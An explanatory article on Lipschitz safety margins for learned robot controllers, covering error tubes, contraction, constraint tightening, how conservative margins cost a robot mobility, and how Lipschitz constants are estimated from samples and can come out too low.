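# Lipschitz Safety Margins for Learned Robot Policies and Their Cost in Mobility

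## What is a Lipschitz safety margin?

In robot motion planning and control, a Lipschitz safety margin is extra room that a robot keeps around its planned motion because some learned part of its software may be wrong. Engineers calculate the margin's size from a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. The margin matters most when a neural network chooses the robot's actions or predicts its motion, because training alone doesn't limit how wrong the network can be.

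### A robot slightly off its path

A delivery robot has to pass a pillar in a hospital corridor. It follows a *learned policy*, a rule trained from data that maps what the robot observes to an action or a planned path. Its planned path, called the *nominal trajectory*, leaves a *clearance* of 30 cm between the robot's body and the pillar. The floor is smoother than the floors in the training data, so the wheels slip and the robot passes 10 cm closer than planned. It still misses the pillar, but a drift of 35 cm would have caused a collision. The designer needs to know before deployment whether a drift that large is possible.

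Good results in training do not rule out large errors. Developers usually judge a policy by its average error on recorded examples, and an average can hide a rare large error. A policy that is off by 1 cm in 99 situations and by 50 cm in the hundredth has an average error of about 1.5 cm. The recordings also cover only some of the situations the robot will meet. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation on learned safety functions, Derajić (2026) points out that a low error at sampled states guarantees nothing between those states or outside the range of the training data.

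Errors can also compound. A robot that drifts off the demonstrated path reaches states that the demonstrations seldom contain, makes a somewhat larger error there, and drifts further. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some systems, an imitating policy's error in execution exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the expert acts smoothly and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. In their proof, the learner faces two possible systems and has too little data to tell which one it is controlling. A smooth imitator that copies the expert well enough on the recorded data will destabilize one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, leaving the controls at zero produced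 larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison.

This worst-case result has exceptions. A policy can avoid it by acting less smoothly, by using randomness that depends on the state, or by committing to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that spread widely enough also help. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two common remedies. The first is action chunking, in which the policy carries out a short sequence of actions without new observations. This prevents the exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. If it isn't, the second remedy is to change the training data, for instance by adding noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings also cover states beside the usual path. A designer cannot tell from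 a low average error on the expert's data alone whether the robot's errors will stay harmless or grow exponentially.

### The constant and its region

A Lipschitz constant replaces the average by a limit that holds for every input in a region. For a function h, it is any number L such that

‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖z₁ − z₂‖

for all inputs z₁ and z₂ in that region. The double bars stand for the size of a difference, for instance an ordinary distance. If L is 2 and two inputs lie 3 cm apart, the outputs lie at most 6 cm apart, and they may well lie closer.

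The term "Lipschitz constant" has slightly different definitions. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply it to any number that satisfies the inequality, whereas *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) reserves it for the smallest one. A safety margin can fail if it is built on a number below the smallest valid one, because that number doesn't satisfy the inequality. A larger number still gives a true bound, but a looser one than necessary.

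Knuth and colleagues give a worked example with a one-dimensional system. They use a *learned dynamics model*, a function trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The model's error is the difference between what the system does and what the model predicts. In the region of interest, this error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1919. Every point in the region is within 0.3633 of a training point, so the error there can exceed the error at the nearest training point by at most 0.1919 × 0.3633, or about 0.070. The largest error at a training point is 0.1161, so the error is at most about 0.186 anywhere in the region, including at unsampled points.

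A *global* Lipschitz constant holds for all possible inputs, while a *local* one need only hold in a stated region. For example, the function x² has a local constant of 2 between −1 and 1 and 20 between −10 and 10, but it has no global constant because its slope grows without limit. In robotics, too, a small change in input can have a large effect. When a gripper is about to touch a table, a millimetre of height determines whether the next command moves the arm freely or presses it against the surface.

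A Lipschitz bound on safety can weaken quickly as the Lipschitz constant of the robot's dynamics, L, increases. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) contains a theorem about a score for the long-run safety of a state. The score's Lipschitz constant is at most that of the momentary safety margin multiplied by the larger of 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γL), where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later moments count. With γ at 0.9, the factor is about 1.8 for L = 1.05 and 10 for L = 1.1, and the theorem no longer applies when L is a little above 1.11. The paper gives contacts as one reason L may be high and the bound weak.

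With a local constant, the margin does not have to account for steep places that the robot never visits, but the constant is valid only while the robot stays in the region. Knuth and colleagues note that the constant in their example can be larger outside the region, so their planner keeps the robot inside. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) instead recomputes local constants at every time step. It acknowledges that estimating them adds *conservatism*, the amount by which a margin exceeds what safety requires, and leaves global estimates, which would support stronger guarantees, to future work.

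### Which function the constant belongs to

A Lipschitz constant always describes one particular function. To speak of "the robot's Lipschitz constant" is meaningless until one says which function is meant, and work on learned robot control uses at least these five:

| Function | Input | Output | What a small constant means |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | Present state and action | Next state | A small deviation now is still small one step later |
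| Error of the learned dynamics model | State and action | True next state minus predicted next state | Near its training data the model is about as accurate as on them |
| Learned policy | Observation | Action | Similar observations lead to similar actions |
| Barrier function | State | A number, zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not | A small movement uses up little of the safety reserve |
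| Map from a planner's internal code to a path | A short list of numbers that selects a behaviour | Planned path | A small change in the code shifts the path only a little |

Confusing these makes a robot seem safer than it is. A policy that always commands full speed ahead has a Lipschitz constant of zero because its output never changes, but it will drive the robot into any wall in its path. The constant limits only how much the action varies, so a low constant doesn't make the action right. An accurate model also doesn't make the robot less sensitive to disturbances. A learned model of a pole balanced on its end may have an error that hardly varies, even though a slight push topples the pole.

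When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) applies this to a planner whose internal code selects, for instance, whether the path passes above or below an obstacle. If the map from code to path has a constant of 4 and the barrier function has a constant of 1, changing the code by 0.05 changes the path's safety reserve by at most 0.2. A barrier function that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle has a constant of 1, because a robot that moves 5 cm cannot change that distance by more than 5 cm. *Latent Barrier Steering* assumes that the learned map also has a constant for the codes in use, and states that its training method encourages this property but does not guarantee it. The product of the constants is also often looser than necessary, because the two functions may be steepest in different places.

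The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units. A drone's state includes both distances and angles, so calculating the constant requires choosing how many degrees count as much as one metre. Constants from different studies are therefore rarely directly comparable.

### Testing a path

The constants are used to calculate a *tube*, the region around the nominal trajectory in which the real robot is proven or estimated to stay. The tube's radius depends on the constants, the model error and the robot's own corrections, and is calculated separately. The basic test is whether the clearance exceeds this radius at every point of the path. In the hospital corridor, where the clearance is 30 cm, a tube with a radius of 20 cm passes, but one with a radius of 35 cm fails even though the nominal trajectory itself touches nothing.

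Knuth and colleagues apply this test by drawing a ball around each planned state, with the error bound as its radius, and requiring that the ball contain no unsafe state. For a simulated quadrotor drone, they enclose the vehicle in a sphere and check the sphere against box-shaped obstacles. A robot arm is harder to check because the ball is in the space of joint angles, while the obstacles are in physical space. For the arm, they sample random joint positions from the ball and check each for collision. They concede that this does not validate the entire ball, though no collisions occurred when they executed the plans.

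Distance alone can be a misleading measure of safety when a robot moves fast. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from a wall, it can no longer brake in time, even though it still has plenty of clearance. Derajić uses the term "inevitable collision states" for states from which no manoeuvre can prevent a crash, and trains barrier functions that take speed, heading and braking power into account.

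A robot can also apply a margin while it is moving, using a *safety filter*. The filter passes the policy's action if it classifies the action as safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. The *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over after a rejection, often braking to a standstill. A filter's *safety margin* can be a distance, but it may also be slack in a safety condition. For example, the filter may require the barrier function to stay above 0.1, although a threshold of zero would be enough if every model were exact.

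### What a larger margin costs

A larger margin covers more error but rules out more paths. A robot 60 cm wide that drives through the middle of a 90 cm doorway has 15 cm on each side, so it may go through with a tube radius of 10 cm but not with one of 20 cm. If the larger radius keeps it out, the robot takes longer by another route or, if there is no other route, stops short of its goal even though a safe path exists. Stopping in this way is called a *deadlock*. A deadlocked robot has lost its *mobility*, or ability to make progress, which researchers measure by goals reached, time taken or the narrowest gap passed.

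The excess can be large. Knuth and colleagues computed an error bound of 0.134 for their quadrotor, but in 100 trials with random start and goal pairs, the largest deviation from the plan was about 0.01. Part of the difference is justified because the bound has to cover conditions that the trials may have missed. But a gap in the wall that was wide enough for all 100 flights could still have failed the safety test.

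A collision count does not measure this loss of mobility. Among fixed obstacles, a robot that never moves has no collisions but completes no tasks, so a fair evaluation must also count the goals reached. Zhang, Li and da Silva note that when a new obstacle blocks most of the chosen route, a corrector that pushes the path clear of it may return a collision-free path that ends far from the goal. When a robot gets stuck among people, the failure is called the freezing robot problem. Derajić lists worst-case planning as a known cause in dense crowds, where the planner finds no permissible forward motion.

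Some stops are correct, and bystanders cannot always tell which. CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports on a driverless car that stopped in a travel lane in Denver shortly before a collision behind it. The driver following it saw no reason for the stop. The operator, Waymo, said the car was yielding to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb.

### When standing still is unsafe

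Many designs treat a standstill as a safe state that the robot can always retreat to. Derajić states that this requires static surroundings and a robot that can remain stopped. An aeroplane in flight fails the second condition, and a car in traffic fails the first because the vehicles around it keep moving.

Recent failures of driverless taxis show the difference, although none of the reports links them to a Lipschitz margin. On 31 March 2026, some of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stationary taxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. According to The Republic, some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had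 stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides.

The danger may also fall on people far from the car. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* describes another Waymo car that stopped on railway tracks in San Diego just as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through a barrier to get off the line. In places like these, the fallback has to be a movement, such as pulling over or clearing the crossing, and that movement needs its own tube and enough clearance.

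## How does a sensitivity bound become a tube around a trajectory?

Engineers calculate a tube's radius by tracking the possible error from one time step to the next, which requires the Lipschitz constant L. The calculation is easier to follow if L is taken as known, although estimating L from data adds error.

### How the error grows

Let eₖ be the distance between the robot's actual and planned states after k steps, and suppose that the robot carries out its planned commands without correcting them. The next distance has two parts. The dynamics carry the present error forward and multiply it by at most L. The step also adds a new error of at most d, for instance from wheel slip, wind or a wrong prediction. Together,

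eₖ₊₁ ≤ L · eₖ + d.

A robot that starts exactly on its plan is off by at most d after one step, Ld + d after two and L²d + Ld + d after three. These terms form a geometric series, whose sum gives

eₖ ≤ d · (L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply k · d if L is exactly 1. For d = 0.01 m, the tube radii are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.10 m | 0.16 m |
| 20 | 0.09 m | 0.20 m | 0.57 m |
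| 50 | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 11.6 m |

If L is below 1, old errors fade and the radius never exceeds d/(1 − L), which is 10 cm for L = 0.9. If L is 1, every error keeps its full size. If L is above 1, old errors grow. With L = 1.1, the 1 cm error from the first step can grow to 6 cm after 20 steps.

This growth makes long plans unusable, and a more accurate model helps little. With a clearance of 30 cm and L = 1.1, the robot can plan 14 steps before the tube reaches the obstacle. Halving d extends the plan to 20 steps, and cutting d to a tenth extends it to 36. With L = 1, the same tenfold reduction in d would extend the plan from 30 steps to 300.

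*A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) contains a more extreme case, with L = 1.8 and disturbances of up to 0.15. From three steps onwards, the tube was larger than the set of permitted states and inputs. A ten-step plan would have required disturbances 99% smaller. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) warns that such a bound can leave a controller with no permissible plan. In both cases the actual error may stay small, but the bound grows too large to be used to prove it.

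With a learned dynamics model, the engineer must also decide which function L describes. If L describes the true dynamics, d only has to cover the model's error at the planned states, but nobody knows the true dynamics exactly. If L describes the model, software can estimate it from the model, but d must cover the model's error throughout the tube, since the robot may go anywhere in it. The calculation is then circular, because the tube's size depends on d, which must hold everywhere inside the tube. One solution is to fix a region first, find a d that holds throughout it, and then check that the resulting tube stays inside.

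### What feedback changes

Most robots do correct their course. Take a system with a single state x, its deviation from the plan, and a command u:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

where x⁺ is the deviation one step later. Without a correction, the deviation grows by 20% per step. If the controller commands u = −0.5x, the two terms combine to x⁺ = 0.7x, and the deviation shrinks by 30% per step. The closed loop, meaning the system together with its controller, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.7.

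An engineer who knows only the separate constants gets a very different loop constant. The system has a constant of 1.2 for the state and 1 for the command, and the controller has a constant of 0.5. A deviation affects the next state both directly and through the controller, and adding the two effects gives 1.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.7. The sum is this large because a Lipschitz constant describes the size of a response but not its direction. The harmful controller u = +0.5x also has a constant of 0.5, and with it the loop constant would be 1.7.

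With d = 0.01 m, the tube's radius after 20 steps is 3 cm for the true loop constant and about 1.9 m without a controller. With the added constants it is about 580 m, which makes a controller that works well appear far worse than none. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019) compares methods that leave out stabilising feedback with one that includes it. Without feedback, the growth constant is often much larger and the tubes become too conservative for long plans.

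The remedy is to analyse the robot and its controller as one function. The planner in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) linearises a learned model along the nominal trajectory. It keeps the full equations, including the signs, and calculates a worst-case tube from the closed loop's response to disturbances. Knuth and colleagues' planner, LMTD-RRT, uses a feedback law that removes the accumulated error within a single step.

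### Contraction

With several state variables, even the true loop constant can be misleading. Suppose a controller halves a robot's position and velocity errors at every step, but also adds the old velocity error to the position error. A robot with a position error of 0 and a velocity error of 1 then has errors of 1 and 0.5 after one step. The ordinary length of the error has risen from 1 to 1.12, although both errors eventually die away. If the engineer multiplies the velocity error by four before computing the length, the length falls from 4 to 2.24. The error measured this way shrinks by at least a third at every step, whatever its starting values.

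Control theorists call such a way of measuring distance a metric, and its weights may vary from state to state. A closed loop is *contracting* if there is a metric in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other at some minimum rate. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) explains that all trajectories in the region then converge, regardless of where they start.

The planned and actual trajectories also approach each other, while disturbances keep pushing them apart. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use this balance to derive the tube size s at time t:

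ds/dt = −ρ · s + w, which gives s(t) = (1 − e^(−ρt)) · w/ρ.

Here ρ is the contraction rate and w is the maximum speed at which disturbances can push the trajectories apart. The tube widens at first but never beyond w/ρ. If ρ is 2 per second and w is 20 cm per second, the limit is 10 cm however long the robot drives.

This bound on the width requires a suitable metric, and the survey notes that finding one can be as hard as finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that proves stability. The survey also notes that contraction typically does not deal with explicit limits on the state, such as walls, so the planner has to handle those separately. The metric may also be valid only in part of the state space, so *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) requires the whole tube to lie inside the region where contraction holds.

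### Two planners with bounded tubes

Tsukamoto and Chung (2021), in *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability*, applied contraction to a learned policy called LAG-ROS. They compared it with a network that simply copies the planned commands. Suppose the copy is off by at most ε, a command error is multiplied by at most b in its effect on the motion, and outside disturbances are at most d. If the robot starts on its plan, its error at time t is at most

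(bε + d)/L · (e^(Lt) − 1).

This is the continuous-time version of the recursion, so L is now a rate. Since a Lipschitz constant cannot be negative, this bound never shrinks, even for a stable robot.

LAG-ROS instead trains its network to copy a contracting controller, so its commands also correct deviations. The bound becomes

(bε + d)/α · √χ · (1 − e^(−αt)),

where α is the contraction rate and √χ is the cost of converting the metric back to ordinary distance. To prepare the training data, the designer chooses ε and d in advance and calculates the tube. A planner then finds example paths that keep the tube clear of obstacles. The training states come from the whole tube, so the data include recoveries from positions beside the path.

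In simulations of a cart balancing a pole under disturbances, the network that copied planned commands succeeded in 40% of 50 runs, while LAG-ROS and the exact contracting controller succeeded in all of them. LAG-ROS calculated a command in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.1 for the exact controller, but used about 9% more control effort. The 100% rate is weak evidence of precision because a run counted as a success if the state came within one tube radius of the target, and that radius approached 3.15. Without the conversion factor, it would have approached 1.25.

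Tsukamoto and Chung also simulated groups of robots among obstacles. LAG-ROS succeeded in more than 90% of runs at every disturbance level. A planner that recalculated its path and tube online stayed below 50%, because it had time only for short plans and some robots got stuck. The tube formula does not explain LAG-ROS's success, because with the stated limit of 0.125 and contraction rate of 0.30 it covers a combined disturbance and learning error of at most 0.0375, and one illustrated run had disturbances of up to 0.4. The theory also assumes that the robot's basic dynamics are known and that ε holds throughout the tube, though Tsukamoto and Chung acknowledge that in practice they can check ε only on test data.

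A fixed tube may be too wide for a gap that the robot itself could pass through. In *Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, Lakshmanan, Gahlawat and Hovakimyan (2020) narrow the tube by adding adaptive control to contraction. The controller predicts the robot's state and estimates the disturbance from the difference between the predicted and actual states. It then smooths the estimate with a filter and subtracts it from the command. The method handles disturbances that act through the same channels as the commands, such as an unexpected force along the direction a motor pushes.

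The tube's radius is the robot's starting error, multiplied by a factor from the metric, plus two allowances that the designer chooses. One allowance covers what the filter leaves uncorrected, and a faster filter can shrink it. The other covers the delay in estimating the disturbance and is inversely proportional to the square root of the adaptation rate, so halving it requires four times the rate. The guaranteed tube narrows as the starting error fades. However, hardware limits the adaptation rate, and a very fast filter makes the controller react so strongly that it may lose robustness.

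In a simulated example with three state variables, contraction alone left the system oscillating under a periodic disturbance. With adaptation, the error stayed below 0.02, about half the radius of 0.041 given by the chosen settings. In another example, the robot hit an obstacle under contraction alone but passed it with allowances of 0.4 and 0.1. The guarantee still requires known limits on the disturbance's size and on how fast it changes with time and with the state. The limit on how fast it changes with the state is a Lipschitz constant, which must still be estimated when adaptation is used.

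More recent work also learns the metric. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a policy for legged robots alongside a network that represents the metric, and limits the Lipschitz constants of both. The training penalises violations of the contraction condition, which makes them less likely, but a penalty alone does not prove that none remain.

### Tightening the constraints

A planner can use the tube without drawing it around every path. It can instead make each safety condition stricter, which engineers call *constraint tightening*. A condition g(x) ≤ 0 becomes

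g(x) + c · s ≤ 0,

where s is the tube size and c is a Lipschitz constant that converts s into the largest possible change in g. If g measures how far the robot has crossed a wall's boundary and s is in metres, c is 1. With a tube of 10 cm, the nominal trajectory must then stay 10 cm from the wall.

This is common in *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the beginning and then plans again. Benders and colleagues distinguish two versions. Tube MPC uses one fixed tube size for the whole plan. Constraint-tightening MPC starts each new plan from the measured state with a tube of size zero that grows along the plan. With the earlier values of 2 per second and 20 cm per second, the margin is 3.9 cm after a quarter of a second, 6.3 cm after half a second and 8.6 cm after one second. The robot therefore keeps less distance from an obstacle it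 is about to pass than from one at the end of the plan.

A growing margin is useful only if the robot can still find a permissible plan at the next update. Benders and colleagues prove that it can, as long as the constraints do not change. Suppose the robot replans after a quarter of a second, when it may be 3.9 cm off its old plan. If it steers back towards that plan, at most 2.4 cm of the deviation remains after another quarter of a second, by which time the new tube has grown to 3.9 cm. The sum, 6.3 cm, equals the margin the old plan already had at that point, so the old path, with corrections, remains permissible. The plan must end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. This argument can fail if obstacles move, so a proof then needs an assumption about how they move.

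The tube can also depend on what the robot is doing. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) calculates the tube's growth from the uncertainty at each predicted state and action, so the margin need not be based on the worst uncertainty everywhere. Because part of the disturbance may increase as the car leaves its plan, the method subtracts the disturbance's Lipschitz constant from the contraction rate. If that constant is as large as the contraction rate, this term no longer shrinks the tube.

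### The gaps between waypoints

Planners often check a path only at separate points, called waypoints. Two waypoints 20 cm apart can lie on opposite sides of a thin post, each almost 10 cm from it, while the straight line between them runs through the post. In an appendix to *Latent Barrier Steering*, Zhang and colleagues prove how large a buffer rules this out. If neighbouring waypoints are at most ℓ apart and the barrier function has a Lipschitz constant L_b, every waypoint needs a barrier value of at least

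L_b · ℓ/2.

Any point on the line between two waypoints is at most ℓ/2 from the nearer one. The barrier value there is at most L_b · ℓ/2 lower than at that waypoint, so it cannot fall below zero. If the barrier function is the distance to the nearest obstacle, L_b is 1 and a spacing of 20 cm requires a buffer of 10 cm. The argument also works for a curved path if ℓ is the length along the curve.

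This buffer protects the planned path, while the tube covers the robot's deviation from it, so the planner has to add the buffer to the tube radius. With a tube radius of 15 cm, the waypoints in this example need 25 cm of clearance. Halving the waypoint spacing reduces the clearance to 20 cm but doubles the number of points to check.

### Tubes for random disturbances

A worst-case tube requires a largest possible disturbance, but common models of random noise, such as the normal distribution, have none. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) points out that any bounded region would therefore fail a worst-case safety test. A *high-probability tube* instead contains the robot's whole trajectory with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the small chance of failure allowed. A guarantee for each step alone is much weaker. If a robot stays within its margin with a probability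 of 99.9% at every step, and the steps are independent, it stays there for 1,000 steps with a probability of only 37%.

Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, shrink the safe region by the tube's radius and plan a noise-free trajectory inside what remains. They take the radius from *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025). For L of at least 1 and a task of T steps, the radius at step t is

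L^t · σ · √( (L^(−2T) − 1)/(L^(−2) − 1) · (a·n + b·log(1/δ)) ),

where σ is the scale of the noise, n is the number of state variables, and a and b are constants that depend on a tuning parameter. For L = 1, the fraction becomes T. The failure probability appears only inside a logarithm under a square root, so reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 widens the tube by at most 41%.

A high-probability tube can be narrower than a worst-case tube, and the difference grows with the length of the plan. Take a system with one state variable, L = 1 and independent errors that average zero and never exceed 1 cm. After 20 steps, the worst-case radius is 0.20 m, and the radius for 99.9% safety is 0.19 m with the best tuning. After 200 steps, they are 2 m and 0.6 m, respectively, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The errors of a learned model may not cancel. If the model underestimates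 slip on a smooth floor, it may err in the same direction at every step. The errors then add up as in the worst case, and the high-probability tube is less safe than its stated 99.9%.

Liu and colleagues also address which Lipschitz constant belongs in the formula. Their planner chooses a command using the robot's measured state, which makes the robot a closed loop. But it applies the same command to the noise-free trajectory in its calculation. If X is the robot's state, x the noise-free state, u the command and w the noise, the gap one step later is

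f(X, u) − f(x, u) + w.

Both terms contain the same u, so the command does not shrink the gap, and the relevant constant is that of the open loop, the system without the planner's feedback. In the earlier example, each new state is 1.2 times the old one plus u. If u is −0.5X for both, the robot stays near zero, but the noise-free trajectory drifts away, multiplying the gap by 1.2 at every step. *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* (2025) also gives both trajectories the same input.

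Feedback narrows the tube only if the designer includes a stabilising controller in f. The robot then receives the correction −0.5X and the noise-free trajectory receives −0.5x, so the gap shrinks by the factor 0.7. Liu and colleagues did this in both of their simulations, bringing L to an estimated 0.96 for a wheeled vehicle and about 0.9985 for a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. The bound on an old error shrinks faster for the quadrotor, despite its larger L, because its time step is 0.001, against 0.1 for the vehicle. After one unit of time, the bound leaves about 22% of the error for the quadrotor and 66% for the vehicle.

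Each simulation had a safety target of at least 99.9%, and all 1,000 sampled trajectories in each were safe. A system that failed 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. The results are therefore consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 0.1%, but 1,000 trials are too few to confirm it.

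## How is the sensitivity bound estimated, and when is the estimate too low?

The tube calculations took the Lipschitz constant L as known, but in practice engineers often estimate it from samples. They evaluate the function at pairs of points, divide the change in output by the distance between the points, and use the largest of these slopes as the estimate. The true constant is the smallest number that is at least as large as every slope in the region, including slopes between points that nobody sampled. Without measurement noise, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and an estimate that is too low is unsafe.

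Suppose a function of one variable is flat except for a steep ramp that fills 1% of the interval. Both points of a random pair land on the ramp with a probability of 0.01%, so a sample of 1,000 pairs has only about a 10% chance of including such a pair. The slope between two points on opposite sides of the ramp is lower than the ramp's own slope, because the same rise is divided by a longer distance. If the ramp lies well inside the interval, half of all samples of 1,000 pairs give a largest slope below about 38% of the true Lipschitz constant.

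Even a small underestimate of L can make the tube much too narrow, because the calculation multiplies by L at every step. In the earlier example with an error of 1 cm per step, an engineer who estimates L as 1 when it is actually 1.1 keeps only 20 cm of clearance after 20 steps, about a third of what the proof requires.

Steep regions are harder to find when the function has many inputs. The simulated quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues has six state variables and six commands, so its model error function has 12 inputs. A steep region that covers a quarter of each input's range fills about 6 hundred-millionths of the total volume. A sample of one million random points has about a 6% chance of including any point in that region.

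Choosing the two points of each pair close together makes the ramp much easier to detect. If they are much closer than the ramp is wide, each pair has almost a 1% chance of landing on the ramp, and at least one of 1,000 pairs will almost certainly land there. But short distances also increase the effect of measurement error on the slope. If each output measurement may be off by 1 mm, the slope between two points 1 cm apart may be off by 0.2.

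### The extreme-value estimator

Knuth and colleagues try to correct the underestimate with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in samples. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of independent random pairs from the region and keep only the largest slope.
2. Repeat this with new batches to collect many such maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a definite upper end, to the maxima.
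4. Check the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data.
5. If the fit passes, add an allowance for statistical error to the curve's upper end.

In the fitted distribution, the probability that a batch's largest slope is at most s is

exp(−((γ − s)/α)^β) for s below γ, and 1 otherwise.

The parameters α and β describe the curve's width and shape, and γ is its upper end. If the maxima follow this distribution, γ is the true constant. The fitted γ can be larger than every slope in the sample, unlike the raw maximum.

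The final estimate is

L̂ = γ̂ + z · ξ,

where γ̂ is the fitted upper end, ξ is its standard error, and z depends on the probability with which L̂ should be high enough. Knuth and colleagues chose 97.5%, for which z is 1.96. For a simulated system with two state variables, they obtained an upper end of 0.117 and an allowance of about 0.0007. For the quadrotor, the values were 0.205 and 0.011. The allowance thus raised the estimate by less than 1% in one case and by about 5% in the other.

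Their planner needs three such constants, one for the model's error and two for parts of the learned model itself. If the three estimates are independent and each has a 97.5% chance of being high enough, the chance that all three are high enough is about 93%. This probability applies to the set of estimates, not to each trip. The guarantee covers every plan made with the constants if all three are high enough, and no plan if any is too low, even if many trips go well. Raising the joint probability to 99% would require about 99.7% for each constant, which would increase the quadrotor's allowance from 0.011 to about 0.015.

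### When the fit passes but the estimate is low

These probabilities hold only in the limit of infinitely large batches, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. With finite batches, the estimator can miss a steep region completely. For example, a function might curve gently except for a steep ramp that fills 0.01% of the interval. Across 50 batches of 1,000 pairs, the chance of any pair having both points on the ramp is about 1 in 2,000. The maxima then usually come from the gentle slopes, and a reverse Weibull distribution may fit them well, so the estimator can return a precise constant that doesn't account for the ramp.

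The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test offers limited protection against a bad fit. It rejects the fit if the p-value is below 0.05, and the two simulated systems had p-values of 0.56 and 0.43. These values show no clear mismatch between the maxima and the fitted curve, but they do not prove that the curve is right. The standard p-value is also too high when the curve was fitted to the same data used in the test, as it is in this algorithm.

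The estimator's samples must also be independent, although the model's training data can come from any source, including demonstrations. Successive states on a robot's recorded route are not independent, because each depends on the one before. Independent samples are easy to obtain in a simulator, which can place the robot in any state, but a real drone cannot start a test at an arbitrary speed and tilt.

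The estimator also assumes deterministic dynamics, where the same state and command always lead to the same next state. If wind or wheel slip changes the outcome, two samples can have identical inputs but different outputs, which makes the slope between them infinite because its denominator is zero. Such randomness tends to make the estimate too high to be useful, or impossible to compute, so it reduces the robot's mobility before it affects safety.

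A single new slope above L̂ shows that the estimate is too low, at least if the measurements are exact, but new data cannot confirm that it is high enough. If 3,000 new independent pairs all have slopes below L̂, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of pairs exceed it, but a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair. Methods that set the margin directly from observed errors don't need such a constant, but they give a different guarantee.

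*Spatiotemporal Tubes based Control of Unknown Multi-Agent Systems for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks* (Basu, Das and Jagtap, 2025) uses a similar estimator without the test or the allowance. The method designs a moving tube for each robot and checks the safety conditions at sampled times. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the tube's edges can move between samples. The estimator draws pairs of times that lie close together, fits a reverse Weibull distribution and takes the distribution's upper end as its estimate of the constant. The estimate converges to the true constant only as the pairs move closer together and their number grows without limit.

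In this application, the estimate can be checked exactly because the edges of the tubes are polynomials in time with known coefficients, and differentiating them gives their steepest slopes. For the four ground robots in one example, the true constants are 3.9463 for the lower edges and 3.8711 for the upper ones. Basu and colleagues report estimates of 3.946 and 3.871, which are accurate to three decimal places but slightly too low, perhaps only because of rounding. The difference is harmless because the safety condition would still hold with constants about three times as large. Still, differentiation would have given a proof without any sampling.

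### Finite differences and grid cells

A robot can also estimate a Lipschitz constant for states near its current one while it moves. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* changes one state variable at a time by a very small amount, re-evaluates the equations of motion and divides the change in the result by the change in the variable. This slope is called a *finite difference*. The paper's example, an aircraft wing in turbulence, has five state variables, so an update for the state takes one evaluation at the current state and five more with one variable changed in each. These six evaluations replace a search over all possible changes.

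A finite difference estimates the slope at one point, while the safety check requires a constant that holds over the whole distance to another state. For x², a tiny change at x = 1 gives a slope of about 2, but the average slope between 1 and 1.5 is 2.5. The wing controller compares the current state with stored safe states some distance away, so its estimate can be too low if the dynamics are steeper in between.

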